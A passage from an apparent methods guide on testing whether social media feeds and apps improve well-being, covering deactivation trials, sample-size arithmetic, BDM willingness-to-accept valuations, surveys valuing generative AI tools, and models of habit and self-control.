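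The researchers then built a third feed from the ten tweets each person had rated most highly. It made readers happier and less angry, sad and anxious than the engagement feed did. But it did this partly by leaving out tweets from people's political opponents, so a feed built on stated preferences might show users fewer opposing views. Because the feed drew on only about twenty tweets per person, the experiment could not show whether people would have welcomed politer tweets from their opponents.

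The audit measured reactions to individual tweets in a single sitting, so the results don't show whether a month of angrier tweets makes people less happy in general. The ranking also influenced the newest-first feed, because people follow accounts it has recommended and may write the sort of tweets it rewards. Milli and colleagues suggest that the long-term effect on what people see could therefore be larger than the one they measured, though they note that other researchers have not found lasting changes in users' beliefs.

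To measure well-being, a tester would randomly assign users to one feed or the other for several weeks and then ask how they were. Experiments on this scale are feasible. *STUDY* (AdNews, 2026) reports on one in which researchers cut exposure to untrustworthy sources by about 70 per cent for more than 15,000 Facebook and Instagram users over three months. They found no measurable effect on beliefs, trust in mainstream media or political polarisation, but these outcomes are poor measures of how users felt.

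### How many people a trial needs

An effect of 0.06 SD is easy to miss, but the tester can calculate beforehand how many people she needs to detect it. If each group has *n* people and she measures well-being in standard deviations, the difference between the two averages varies by chance between trials, with a standard error of √(2/*n*). In the usual two-sided 5 per cent test, a difference is statistically significant only if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. For 80 per cent of trials to reach significance, the true effect must be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.80 in all. Setting the effect *d* equal to 2.80 × √(2/*n*) gives *n* = 15.7 / *d*².

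| True effect | People per group | If baseline answers correlate 0.6 with final ones | If only half the group stays off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 SD | 175 | 112 | 700 |
| 0.1 SD | 1,570 | 1,005 | 6,280 |
| 0.06 SD | 4,360 | 2,790 | 17,440 |

A trial needs four times as many people to detect an effect half as large. Asking the same questions before the trial reduces the number needed, because the tester can then account for differences that were there from the start. If the two sets of answers have a correlation of *r*, the required sample shrinks to 1 − *r*² of its original size, or 64 per cent when *r* is 0.6. If half of the treated group ignores the instruction to stay off the product and gets no benefit, the average effect halves and the trial needs four times as many people.

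Even the Instagram experiment was slightly too small by this standard. Its p-value implies a standard error of about 0.017 SD, so it could reliably detect only effects of about 0.05 SD or larger, and the effect it found was 0.041 SD.

Most earlier trials were far smaller. Allcott and colleagues found seven that took people off social media for at least a week, and the largest had 1,955 participants. The biggest effect, 0.47 SD, came from a one-week trial with 140 people. With 70 people per group, a difference has to exceed about 0.33 SD to be statistically significant. If the true effect were 0.1 SD, any trial of that size that found a significant benefit would overstate it at least threefold. If researchers also tend to publish only significant results, the published average will be too high. The average of the seven, weighted by precision, was 0.11 SD, nearly twice the Facebook result.

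The same caution applies to the newest meta-analysis, the preprint *Effect of Social Media Constraints on Mental Health*. It pools 35 trials with 7,160 participants, about 200 per trial, and estimates that restricting social media has an effect of 0.36 SD on well-being (95 per cent confidence interval 0.10 to 0.63), 0.22 SD on depressive symptoms and 0.19 SD on anxiety. For several outcomes, results varied between trials much more than chance would explain. The meta-analysis includes only trials whose control groups used social media freely, which excludes the election experiments, even though each of those had more participants than all 35 trials combined.

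Most of the pooled trials lasted one to three weeks and involved people of college age. *The effects of social media restriction* (2025), another meta-analysis, covers 32 articles whose participants were 23 years old on average and 70 per cent female. If some platforms especially affect young women, as the Instagram results hint, averages from these trials will not hold for everyone. The preprint's estimate that briefly cutting use worldwide could relieve 17.5 per cent of cases of depressive symptoms therefore goes well beyond the evidence.

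The length of the break may explain some of the disagreement. Ferguson's 2024 meta-analysis pooled 27 experiments and found no effect distinguishable from zero. Thrul, Devkota and colleagues reanalysed it in a preprint, *Social Media Reduction or Abstinence Interventions Are Providing Mental Health Benefits*, objecting that Ferguson had not considered how long people stayed off. A critical post on the blog Shores of Academia, *Fundamental Flaws in Meta-Analytical Review of Social Media Experiments*, split Ferguson's figures by length and got −0.18 SD for breaks of one day, +0.02 for one week and +0.20 for several weeks. The blog's author was arguing against Ferguson, and each category contains few studies, but the preprint by Thrul and colleagues also found larger effects on depressive symptoms in longer trials. People may need time to get over missing an app before they notice any benefit.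 Anyone who can run a test for only a week should expect a less clear result.

### People who don't stay off, and people who leave

In an experiment by Castelo and colleagues, 467 people agreed to block mobile internet for two weeks, but only 266 set up the block, and 119 kept it on for at least ten of the fourteen days. Compliance was higher in the election experiments. During the five weeks when only the treated groups were paid to stay off the platform, they used it on 15 to 20 per cent of days, compared with about 90 per cent for the control groups.

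The safest analysis compares everyone according to the group they were assigned to, whether or not they did what they agreed to do. This intention-to-treat analysis measures the effect of *offering* a break. To estimate the effect of actually taking one, Allcott and colleagues divided the difference in mood by the difference in use. Use in the treated Facebook group was about 87 per cent lower, so a raw difference of about 0.052 SD becomes 0.060 SD. The result applies to people whom $150 persuaded to stay off, and doesn't directly measure the effect on those who would have needed more.

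Dropping the people who didn't comply partly undoes random assignment, because those who managed ten days may have been the ones who were enjoying the intervention. When Castelo and colleagues dropped them in a secondary analysis, the gain in well-being rose from 0.45 to 0.50 SD.

A finding of no effect means very little when hardly anyone complies. ConsumerAffairs' *Social media limits may not be the wellness fix young adults need* (2026) describes four attempts to repeat a 2018 trial that had found benefits from limiting social media. In the first three, most participants in the restricted groups had to keep to 30 minutes a day. Of the 346 with follow-up data, only 10 per cent managed it for even one week. In the fourth, the limit was an hour a day, and more than half the participants never met it. The researchers found no meaningful improvement in well-being. This is reasonable evidence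 that telling young adults to use social media less doesn't make them happier, but it doesn't show what would happen if they did use it less.

Asking people to use a product less may work better than asking them to give it up. *Does putting down your smartphone make you happier?* describes a week-long German trial that compared giving up smartphones with cutting use by an hour a day. Both helped, but the gains were larger and more stable four months later among those who had only cut back. However, participants reported their own phone use, and such reports are unreliable, so testers should record use automatically wherever they can.

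Dropout can also bias a trial, particularly when more people leave one group than the other. In the election experiments, 10 per cent of the Facebook sample and 13 per cent of the Instagram sample did not finish, and the treated groups were about two percentage points more likely to complete the final survey. This gap matters because the effects are small. If the additional 2 per cent who left the control group had been one SD happier than the rest, losing them would have lowered the control group's average by about 0.02 SD, a third of the Facebook effect.

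To test how much the extra responses in the treated group could matter, Allcott and colleagues calculated bounds that assume the extra respondents were the group's happiest or unhappiest members. The Facebook index stayed above zero under both assumptions, but the Instagram index did not.

Dropout can limit a trial's findings even when it is similar in both groups. In the mobile internet trial, 70 per cent of one group and 64 per cent of the other completed all three surveys, a difference that could easily be chance. But those who stayed had better mental health at the start than those who left, so the results may not apply to people who were already struggling.

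### Where the time goes

People who give up one app tend to spend much of that time on others. Allcott and colleagues tracked phone use for more than a quarter of the Facebook sample and a quarter of the Instagram sample. Those who left Facebook spent 37 fewer minutes a day on it but only about nine fewer minutes on their phones, so other apps took up roughly three-quarters of the time they had spent on Facebook. Those who left Instagram spent 20 fewer minutes a day on it and used all of that time on other apps.

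The Instagram experiment therefore compared Instagram with TikTok, YouTube, web browsers and whatever else people used instead. If most of these also rank their content to increase use, removing one of them does little to measure the influence they share, which could have an effect much larger than 0.041 SD. Castelo and colleagues blocked internet access for every app, which removed most of the substitutes on the phone, though people could still use a laptop. Tracking also corrects people's impressions of what they did. In the 2018 Facebook experiment, which relied on participants' self-reports, more of the freed time seemed to go to offline activities.

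### What participants expect

An experiment can't remove Facebook without participants noticing. If people believe that social media is bad for them, they may feel better during a break because they expect to, or say they feel better because they have guessed what the researchers hope to find. The participants in the mobile internet trial knew they had joined a study of smartphones and well-being. Castelo and colleagues acknowledge that this could have affected their results and suggest that future trials give the control group another activity that people believe will help.

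The study included one measure that is harder to influence, a test in which people press a key when they see a city and hold back when they see a mountain. Accuracy improved by 0.23 standard deviations of people's changes in score, and it did not improve in the waiting group. This is some evidence of a real effect on attention, but it doesn't confirm the larger gains in well-being, which were self-reported.

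This problem is central to a dispute over a study that Meta never published. Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried 'Causal' Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025) describes court filings by American school districts that are suing Meta and other platforms. According to the filings, Meta scientists worked with the survey firm Nielsen in 2020 on a study code-named Project Mercury, in which people stopped using Facebook for a week. The filings quote internal Meta documents as saying that these people reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. They allege that Meta then called off further work and declared internally that the "existing media narrative" about the company had tainted the results.

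The filings also describe objections from Meta's staff. One researcher allegedly wrote that "the Nielsen study does show causal impact on social comparison". Another worried that keeping quiet would be like tobacco companies knowing cigarettes were harmful and not telling anyone.

Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, says the company stopped the study because its method was flawed. In comments quoted by Legal Reader, he called it a pilot to test whether Meta's precautions against expectation effects would work before later stages. "Unfortunately, they did not," he said. Fast Company reports that, according to the filing, some staff rejected the explanation about media coverage. In November 2025 the underlying documents were not public, and Meta had asked the court to strike them.

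Stone's objection is serious, since by 2020 anyone leaving Facebook for a week could have read plenty about its supposed harms. But it applies to almost every deactivation experiment, including those that companies like, and it is a claim about participants' beliefs that needs testing. A researcher could ask everyone before the trial how they expect a break to affect them, then see whether only those who expected to benefit improve. In the election experiments, the control groups also took a one-week break, and people who stayed off Facebook for six weeks still reported feeling slightly better than they did. That counts against the idea that joining a deactivation study produces the whole gain, though people may also have expected more from the longer break. Allcott and colleagues say they cannot rule out effects of expectation.

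Changing how a product behaves largely avoids the difficulty. Users can agree in advance to see one of two rankings without being told which, and they are unlikely to guess if the difference is subtle. Neither group then has a particular reason to expect to feel better than the other.

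## Measuring what users would accept to give the product up

A well-designed trial measures how people feel without a product. To compare that with the choice-based standard, the tester also needs an honest answer about how much each person would want to be paid for the break. If she pays Marta whatever Marta asks for, Marta will ask for more than the $100 she would accept. If no money is at stake, Marta has no reason to lie but little reason to think hard about her answer. Economists have had a solution since 1964, the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak (BDM) procedure.

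### Why an honest price pays best

In a BDM procedure, Marta's answer settles whether she makes a deal, while chance sets the price:

1. The tester asks Marta for the smallest payment she would accept to stay off the app for four weeks.
2. A computer draws an offer at random, without regard to her answer.
3. If the offer is higher than her figure, she stays off the app and receives the full offer.
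4. If the offer is lower, she receives nothing and carries on as usual.

Suppose four weeks of using the app are actually worth $100 to Marta. The table shows how much better or worse off she ends up than if she had kept using it as usual.

| Offer drawn | She asks for $70 | She asks for $100 | She asks for $130 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $60 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $85 | −$15 | 0 | 0 |
| $115 | +$15 | +$15 | 0 |
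| $150 | +$50 | +$50 | +$50 |

If she asks for $130, she misses the $115 offer, which would have left her $15 ahead. If she asks for $70, the $85 offer commits her to a break she would need $100 to accept. Neither figure gets her a better price, because the computer sets the price without using her figure.

The penalty for naming the wrong price depends on how the offers are spread. Let *v* be what the break really costs her and *b* the figure she names, and suppose every offer from $0 to $170 is equally likely. Her expected gain is then [(170 − *v*)² − (*b* − *v*)²] / 340. Only the second term depends on her answer, and it is zero when *b* equals *v*, so she does best by naming her true price. If that price is $100, asking for $70 or $130 costs her 30²/340, or about $2.65 on average, and asking for $110 costs her 29 cents. She therefore has little reason to work out her price to the nearest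 $10, and the answers are likely to be rough.

### Four weeks off Facebook

In 2018, two years before the election experiments, Allcott and colleagues built the BDM procedure into a randomised trial. They used the same question to learn what payment each user would accept and to choose who would take the break.

The researchers recruited people through Facebook advertisements that offered "an easy $30" for a study of internet browsing and did not mention Facebook. Participants had to use Facebook for more than 15 minutes a day. On 11 October everyone deactivated their account for 24 hours, then named a price to stay off for four weeks, until just after the American midterm elections. Because everyone had already deactivated, the price reflected going without Facebook and not the nuisance of deactivating. The researchers tested whether participants understood the procedure, and they kept the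 range of possible offers secret because earlier studies had found that knowing the range changes the prices people name.

The researchers made offers to 2,743 people. About a third of the offers were $102, about two-thirds were $0, and 0.2 per cent were random amounts up to $170, which gave people a reason to answer honestly across that range. They chose $102 because a pilot had suggested that many people would ask for exactly $100. In the study, 61 per cent asked for less than $102. Among them, those who drew $102 took the break and those who drew $0 did not, so chance alone determined who was in the treatment group (580 people) and who was in the control group (1,081). People got a further $15 only if they kept to the deal, which discouraged them from naming a low price and backing out if the offer disappointed them.

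During the break, the researchers checked the public profile pages of people who were supposed to be off Facebook. They did this about four times a day, and checked everyone else's pages once every four days. The treatment group was off Facebook in 90 per cent of the checks. Fewer than 2 per cent of either group failed to finish the final survey, so dropout is much less of a worry than in the 2020 experiments.

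Leaving Facebook freed about an hour a day. People reported spending less time on other social media (0.27 SD) and on the rest of the internet (0.14 SD), and more time watching television alone (0.17 SD), on other solitary activities away from screens (0.25 SD) and with friends and family (0.16 SD). But they did not list more friends they had met in person during the previous week. Some of the drop in other internet use may come from the rules of the experiment, since logging in to another app with a Facebook account would have reactivated Facebook. The treatment group also spent eight fewer minutes a day on the news, scored slightly lower on a news quiz and had less polarised political views.

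The index of well-being rose by 0.09 SD. Life satisfaction improved by 0.12 SD, anxiety by 0.10, depression by 0.09 and happiness by 0.08. On the seven-point happiness scale, where the control group averaged 4.47, the gain was 0.12 points. Allcott and colleagues put the overall effect at 25 to 40 per cent of the effect of psychological interventions such as self-help or group training. They also compared heavy and light Facebook users in the same sample, as a study without random assignment would. Heavy users were less happy by a margin that implied an effect of about 0.23 SD, more than twice the experimental estimate, probably because unhappy people use Facebook more.

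Participants also received a daily text message asking how happy they were at that moment, how lonely they were, or what they had mostly felt over the past ten minutes, and they answered more than nine in ten. The treatment group's answers were 0.01 to 0.06 SD better, but none of the differences was statistically significant. This is only weak evidence that the break had no effect, because the standard error with groups of this size is about 0.05 SD before any adjustment for people's earlier answers. The trial could easily have missed a real gain of 0.06 SD. Still, a tester would have reported no detectable benefit from the break if she had registered momentary mood as her primary outcome, and a clear benefit if she had registered life satisfaction.

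About 80 per cent of the treatment group said the break had been good for them, and the most common answer was the strongest one available. The control group, asked about its single day off, also leaned that way, though its most common answer was neutral. The treatment group's answers were more spread out, with more people at both extremes. One participant said in an interview that they had been "way less stressed", while another, who spent a lot of time alone, felt cut off. The second experience seems less typical, since people who were less happy and saw others less at the start gained more from leaving, on average.

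The researchers also asked participants whether the study had an agenda. In both groups, 35 per cent thought it was meant to show that Facebook is bad for people. If those people had been giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted, the effects would have been larger among them, but they weren't. This doesn't rule out the expectation effects that Meta's spokesman raised about Project Mercury, because people can expect to feel better without thinking the study has an agenda.

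Many people used Facebook less after the experiment. A week later, 11 per cent of the treatment group still had their accounts deactivated, compared with 3 per cent of the control group. After nine weeks, the figures were 5 and 2.5 per cent. About a month after the break, the treatment group reported using the Facebook app for 12 fewer minutes a day than the control group, a difference of 23 per cent. But among iPhone users who copied the figure from their phone's usage record, the reduction was only 8 per cent and could have been due to chance.

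### The price before and after the break

The median price for the four weeks was $100, and almost 20 per cent of people asked for more than $500. Allcott and colleagues counted any answer above $1,000 as $1,000, which gave a mean of $203. After they reweighted the sample to resemble American Facebook users, the mean was $180 and the median was still $100. For the platform as a whole, the standard calculation gives:

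172 million users × $180 = $31 billion

That is the consumer surplus from about four weeks of Facebook, if people's prices reflect what it does for them.

If people misjudge a product, a month without it might teach them something, and the price they would accept to give it up should change. To measure this, the researchers asked participants how much they would need to be paid to give it up for a second four-week period, first on 11 October and again on 8 November, when the break ended. A coin toss would decide which answer counted, and a few people would receive real offers, so participants had a reason to take both questions seriously.

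The control group's price for the second period rose between the two dates, and some people explained that they had not thought about Thanksgiving. The treatment group's price fell. With all answers capped at $170, it dropped by $14.36 relative to the control group, from an earlier average of $103. With a cap of $1,000, it dropped by $18.22 from an average of $135.

$14.36 / $103 = 13.9 per cent

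$18.22 / $135 = 13.5 per cent

Both results are close to 14 per cent, but the one with the higher cap is much less precise. The published standard errors imply a range of roughly 9 to 19 per cent with the lower cap and 2 to 25 per cent with the higher cap.

A 14 per cent fall leaves most of the value intact. It reduces the treatment group's average from $103 to about $89, and the national total from $31 billion to about $27 billion. The national estimate assumes that people who asked for $102 or more, none of whom took the break, would have lowered their prices by the same proportion.

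Another reason to treat 14 per cent as an upper estimate is that the payment for the first period may have raised the treatment group's initial prices for the second. They set those prices just after learning that they would receive $102 for the first period, and the prices jumped. Some said that eight weeks away would be much harder to arrange than four, but their comments also suggested that the $102 had stuck in their minds. If its influence faded over the month, part of the later fall in prices did not come from learning what life without Facebook was like.

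The legal scholar Sunstein (2026), in *Social media, wasting time, and product traps*, describes the same result as a fall in the median from $100 to about $86. But the 14 per cent is a fall in the average, measured against a control group, and the experiment's main text gives no median for the second month. The puzzle he raises remains after this correction, since people who had just had a slightly better month still wanted a lot of money to repeat it.

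### A trap in comparing the two results

In the experiment, people who named a price for giving up Facebook asked for $180 a month on average, and those who asked for less than $102 felt 0.09 SD better without it. Because the two figures describe different groups, they can't be combined into a single claim about users.

Marta's two friends would want $20 and $240 to give up their app. If a tester offered $102, Marta and the first friend could take the break, and the tester would learn how it affected them. The second friend would refuse, so the tester would not learn how a break affects her, even though she accounts for $240 of the $360 that the app is worth to the three of them.

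The same is true of the Facebook sample. The 61 per cent who asked for less than $102 contributed at most 0.61 × $102, or $62, to the unweighted mean of $203. At least $141, or about 70 per cent, therefore came from people whose well-being without Facebook nobody measured. If Facebook makes those people happier, their prices are consistent with its effect on their well-being, and the two conflict only among users who value Facebook less.

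Allcott and colleagues compared trial participants who had named higher prices with those who had named lower ones and found no clear difference in the effect on well-being. This is some evidence that the result holds more widely. But everyone in that comparison had asked for less than $102, and they may have little in common with someone who wants $600.

The simplest remedy is to report the average price that participants in the well-being trial would accept to give the product up, next to their change in well-being. To study people who didn't take part, the tester would have to offer much more money. Detecting an effect of 0.1 SD takes about 1,570 people in each group, so at $600 each, the treatment group alone would cost $942,000.

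### Which result should count

The people who took the break felt better while off Facebook, but they would still have wanted money to leave it. Allcott and colleagues left open whether well-being or price should take priority, and whether the price people asked before the break or after it was the better guide. People may not have known what they were missing when they named the first price, and the experiment had changed their habits by the time they named the second.

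"The Welfare Effects of Social Media" offers two interpretations of the valuations. The first is that they fell only modestly after the break, which supports the usual view that Facebook is worth billions of dollars to its users. The second is that the fall and the influence of the $102 offer are reasons to distrust such valuations. The paper concludes that Facebook's benefits are large and its harms are real, which describes the data fairly but doesn't settle whether a typical user would be better off leaving.

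Sunstein (2025), in *Willingness To Pay*, makes a practical case for using prices anyway. He argues that governments and markets rely on them because they seem to be the most workable way to capture what people gain and lose, though they are imperfect, especially for things people have no experience of. Facebook's users knew the product well, but they were pricing a month without it, and most of them probably had little experience of that.

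### Other prices for the same service

Researchers have valued Facebook in several ways, and their estimates vary widely. Allcott and colleagues cite the 2018 working-paper version of Brynjolfsson, Collis and Eggers's *Using massive online choice experiments to measure changes in well-being* (2019), in which Americans in an online panel would have accepted an average of $48 to give up Facebook for a month. The median for a group of European students was $175. In *How much is social media worth?* (2018), Corrigan, Alhabash and colleagues ran auctions and paid the winners to deactivate their accounts for up to a year. Sunstein simply asked people, first in a pilot survey of 439 Facebook users and then in a nationally representative one.

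| Study | Length of break | Did people really have to leave? | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allcott and colleagues | Four weeks | Yes, with regular checks | $100 | $180 |
| Brynjolfsson, Collis and Eggers, 2018 version | One month | Hardly ever | – | $48 |
| Corrigan and colleagues | Up to one year | Yes | – | $1,139 to $1,921 a year |
| Sunstein, pilot | One month | No | $59 | $75 |
| Sunstein, current users in the larger survey | One month | No | $99 | $96 |

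The estimates vary partly because some participants had more reason to take the question seriously. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors told participants that they would hold one person in 200 to their choice and, with permission, check that person's last login. Ten people were drawn, and one gave permission. People would accept less money for a month off Facebook if nobody enforced it, which may explain part of the gap between $48 and $180. Allcott and colleagues also had heavier users, because they excluded anyone who used Facebook for 15 minutes a day or less.

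Converting prices to a common length of time doesn't make them comparable. Thirteen times the four-week price of $180 is $2,340 a year, more than any of the yearly averages from the auctions. Several studies, including the Facebook experiment, have found that the price per day changes with the length of the break, so a tester should ask about the same period over which she measures well-being.

Sunstein also asked other users what they would pay for a month of Facebook. In the pilot, the median answer was $1, and 46 per cent would pay nothing. In the larger survey, current users would pay a median of $5 but wanted $99 to give it up. People often ask about twice as much to give something up as they would pay to get it, but here the ratio is about 20 to 1. Using the means, Facebook's estimated value would be less than a fifth as large if based on willingness to pay ($17.58) rather than willingness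 to accept ($95.54).

The low figure may be a protest against paying for something that has always been free. *Valuing Facebook* (2019), Sunstein's earlier article on the survey, acknowledges that the high figure may be a protest too. Economists usually prefer willingness to accept for people who already have a product, as users of a free app do. But in the larger survey, the median price for leaving was $99 or $100 for eight of the nine platforms, from LinkedIn to WhatsApp, and $88 for YouTube. People are unlikely to value such different services so equally, so many may have picked a round number. The $100 median in the Facebook experiment may partly reflect the same habit, even though that experiment involved real money.

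### The price of giving up generative AI

The newest valuations, of chatbots and similar tools, come from *What is Generative AI Worth?*, for which Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) surveyed American users in July 2025 and March 2026. Each person answered one hypothetical yes-or-no question about whether they would give up all AI tools, such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude or Copilot, for a month in exchange for a sum chosen at random from seven amounts between $1 and $500. The survey did not use the BDM procedure.

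If enough people are asked about each amount, their answers give a curve showing the share of users who would refuse each price. The median is the price that half would refuse. The mean is the area under the curve, because each additional dollar adds to the total for everyone who would still refuse. The researchers stopped the curve at $500, so they counted anyone who would refuse $500 as having a price of exactly $500.

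In March 2026, the mean was $124.50 a month and the median was about $11. The total for a year follows directly:

$124.50 × 115.3 million users × 12 months = $172 billion

Half of the users would give up every AI tool for a month for about the price of a lunch, so the total depends mostly on the other half. The 12 per cent who would refuse even $500 contribute $60 (0.12 × $500) to the mean of $124.50, which is nearly half of it. Regular users had a median about $37 higher than infrequent users. The mean was $98 in 2025, but growth in the median is harder to determine because the paper gives the 2025 figure as $3.39 in one place and $2.27 in another.

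Nguyen's *What is generative AI worth?* updates these results with a July 2026 survey and puts the yearly total at $183 billion, up 58 per cent from $116 billion in July 2025. (The same research group estimated $97 billion for 2024, in a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025).) The value per user fell slightly between March and July, so the latest growth came from new users rather than from people becoming more attached to the tools.

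The studies differ too much to conclude from their medians that people would give up generative AI far more readily than Facebook. The Facebook participants typed in a price, which encourages round numbers, and all of them used the product for more than 15 minutes a day. The AI surveys offered a single sum, and 15 per cent of their sample rarely used the tools. Hypothetical questions can also produce different answers from real offers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that the bias is probably similar in each survey, so changes over time are more informative than the levels.

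Their survey did not ask how people felt, and the researchers say their total leaves out possible harms such as digital addiction and the loss of expertise. To compare a well-being result with the $124.50, a tester could borrow most of the Facebook design, including the compulsory first day and the second round of prices. Enforcing the break would be harder. Anyone can check whether a Facebook profile is active, but AI tools are now built into search engines and customer service lines, and a participant could use one without meaning to. The tester would probably have to remove only a single chatbot, and the price would then depend on how easily people could switch to another.

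## Finding out why valuations and well-being disagree

When users ask for money to leave a product and then feel better without it, a tester will learn more by looking for the cause than by choosing which standard to trust. The main possible causes are overuse and misjudgement, pressure to use the product because others do, wants that a well-being score doesn't count, and a badly measured price. More than one can apply to the same user, but each has different signs, which the tester can look for by adding a measurement to the trial.

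### Habit, self-control and wrong predictions

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare a feed to a bowl of potato chips at a party. A guest who empties the bowl may love chips, or may hope the host will move it out of reach. A host who judges only by what guests eat will refill the bowl either way.

Their model splits a user into two selves. The deliberate self compares each post with what else she could do with the time. The impulsive self reacts to the post in front of her, and if it appeals, she goes on to the next one before the deliberate self has a say. Four quantities describe a visit:

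- *v* is the average value of a post to the deliberate self while she is still interested.
- *W* is the value of spending the same time elsewhere.
- *q* is the chance, after each post, that she is still interested.
- *p* is the chance that a post hooks the impulsive self, which the paper calls "moreishness".

Her interest lasts for 1/(1 − *q*) posts on average, and she gains *v* − *W* on each. The impulsive self then keeps her there for another *p*/(1 − *p*) posts, which give her nothing and cost her *W* each. Therefore:

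Posts viewed = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

Net value = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

The deliberate self foresees all this and opens the app only if the net value is positive. Suppose that for Marta, *W* is 1, *v* is 1.5 and *q* is 0.9, so her interest lasts ten posts on average. The table shows what happens as the company makes its posts harder to resist.

| Chance that a post hooks her (*p*) | Posts per visit | Net value to her |
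|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 13 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0 (19 if she came) | 0 (−4 if she came) |

Raising *p* from 0 to 0.8 increases engagement by 40 per cent and cuts the value of a visit by 80 per cent. Engagement peaks at 15 posts, when *p* is five-sixths and a visit is worth nothing to her. If *p* rises any further, she quits abruptly, and a company that had watched engagement climb would not know why.

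The company could also have reached 14 posts by making them interesting for longer. With *p* at 0 and an average interest of 14 posts, a visit would be worth 7 to her instead of 1, and the engagement data would look the same. Hooks can also raise the value of a visit. If posts that are harder to resist are also somewhat better, say with *v* equal to 1.5 + 0.4*p*, the value of a visit rises from 5 to 6 as *p* goes from 0 to 0.5, and then falls.

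However, overuse alone can't produce the disagreement. Marta's deliberate self stays away whenever a visit would leave her worse off, so on average she never loses by having the app. Her price for giving it up would already account for the time she wastes. She would ask for money to give up the app and also feel better without it only if she misjudged it. If she believes that *p* is 0.5 when it is really 0.9, she expects a visit to be worth 4 and gets −4.

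In *Digital Addiction* (2021), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song measured both overuse and misjudgement in an experiment. They define addiction as a combination of habit formation, in which use today increases demand for use tomorrow, and self-control problems, in which people use more than they would have chosen in advance. In the spring of 2020 they recruited about 2,000 American adults, who installed software that recorded their use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers on Android phones.

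The researchers offered a random quarter of the participants $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks, and announced the offer three weeks before that period began. Independently, they gave a random 60 per cent a feature for setting daily time limits on each app. Changes to a limit took effect the next day, and most people could not override a limit immediately.

The payments cut use by 56 minutes a day, or 39 per cent. After they stopped, the paid group still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the control group for three weeks, and 12 minutes less for the next three, as one would expect from a habit that takes time to rebuild. Participants predicted this persistence fairly well. Yet they barely cut back before the payments began, although doing so would have made the paid weeks easier.

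The optional time limits cut use by 22 minutes a day, or 16 per cent, over 12 weeks. At the end, 78 per cent of those who had the feature were still setting limits tight enough to restrict their use. On average, people gave up $4.20 to keep the feature for three weeks. People who pay to restrict their own future use expect to use more than they want to. People in the control group also underestimated their future use by about six minutes a day, or 4 per cent, even though the survey had just reminded them of their recent use.

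To estimate how much use comes from poor self-control, the researchers first put a price on temptation. Since $2.50 an hour cut use by 56 minutes a day, a cut of a full hour a day would take about $2.68 an hour. The limits cut use by 24.3 minutes a day in their first three weeks, which gives:

24.3/60 × $2.68 = $1.09 an hour

A charge of $1.09 an hour would therefore reduce people's use to what they would choose in advance, assuming that the limits removed all temptation. Because each minute of overuse leads to more use later, habit roughly doubles the overuse in the long run, from 24 minutes a day to 48, or 31 per cent of the 153 minutes a day that participants spent on the six apps.

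The 16 per cent was measured in an experiment, whereas the 31 per cent depends on the model. The model implies that the effect of the limits should grow as the habit fades, but the effect shrank slightly during the study. However, most of the alternative assumptions that Allcott and colleagues tried gave figures above 31 per cent. Both figures include web browsers, which people use for much besides social media.

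The payments raised an index of well-being by 0.09 SD, and the limits raised it by 0.04 SD, an effect small enough that it could be chance. The p-value for the payments was 0.09 after a correction for testing several outcomes, so that result is only suggestive. The gain from the payments came mostly from better concentration and less distraction, with no clear change in happiness, life satisfaction, anxiety or depression. Four weeks off Facebook in 2018 also raised well-being by 0.09 SD and freed about as much time each day, but it improved life satisfaction and reduced anxiety.

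The loss from overuse also looks small in dollar terms. Overuse averages 24.3 minutes a day, and its cost rises from nothing on the first minute to $1.09 an hour on the last, so the loss is half of 24.3/60 × $1.09, or about 22 cents a day. That is $4.62 over three weeks, or roughly $6 over four, compared with the $180 that Facebook users asked for on average to give up the site for a month. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) put the national loss at $20.3 billion a year in a policy brief also called *Digital addiction*. They stress that people can use a product more than they would like and still get a lot out of it, and they cite estimates that individual platforms create between $50 billion and over $300 billion a year in consumer surplus. Those estimates, though, are based on the kind of price that the well-being results call into question. The $4.62 also leaves out any direct effect of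 the accumulated habit on how people feel, which the experiment could not measure.

Self-control problems are therefore common but, on these figures, too small to explain why someone would want $180 to give up a product that makes her feel worse. Wrong predictions would have to account for most of the gap, but the experiment tested people's predictions of their use, not of their feelings. The most useful extra measurement is to ask people before a break how they expect to feel during it, then compare their answers with how they report feeling. If they expected to feel worse and felt better, the price they named before the break was based partly on a mistake, and it should fall when the tester asks again. In the 2018 trial, the price fell by at most about 14 per cent.

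The tester can also look at who gains. In *Digital Addiction*, the payments and the limits improved a combined index of survey answers two to three times as much among people who scored high on addiction or had said at the start they wanted to restrict their use. If a break helps those people and hardly anyone else, overuse is a likely cause of the disagreement.

Kleinberg and colleagues propose further checks that a company could run on its own data. It could ask users how long they had meant to stay and compare the answer with how long they stayed. Marta, for example, meant to read 10 posts and read 14. It could insert a pause in the feed and see how many people leave at once. It could also check whether visits are getting longer while fewer people visit.

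A survey after each visit is harder to interpret. If ratings keep falling as visits get longer, the feed is keeping people scrolling after they lose interest. But ratings can rise even when the feed has this problem. With *p* at 0.8, Marta's ten-post visits are worth about −0.3 on average and her thirty-post visits about 4.4, because she has usually been interested for most of a visit that long. Her impulsive self still wastes four-fifths of what she could have gained.

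### Other people's use

Part of Marta's $100 makes up for being left out while her dance class stays on the app, a cost that would vanish if the whole class left. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, measured it with American college students in 2023. The November 2024 manuscript of the paper describes three questions that they put to 371 TikTok users and, in a separate wave, 235 Instagram users:

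1. How much would you need to deactivate your account for four weeks while everyone else carries on?
2. How much would you need if we had also asked all participating students at your university to deactivate for money?
3. If you could choose for all participating students to deactivate, yourself included, how much would you need, or how much would you pay?

The researchers used a version of the BDM procedure in which each student accepts or rejects a random offer, and further offers narrow her price to a $20 range. They said they would carry out the collective deactivation if they recruited more than two-thirds of the students at a university, and would pay the other students the amounts those students required.

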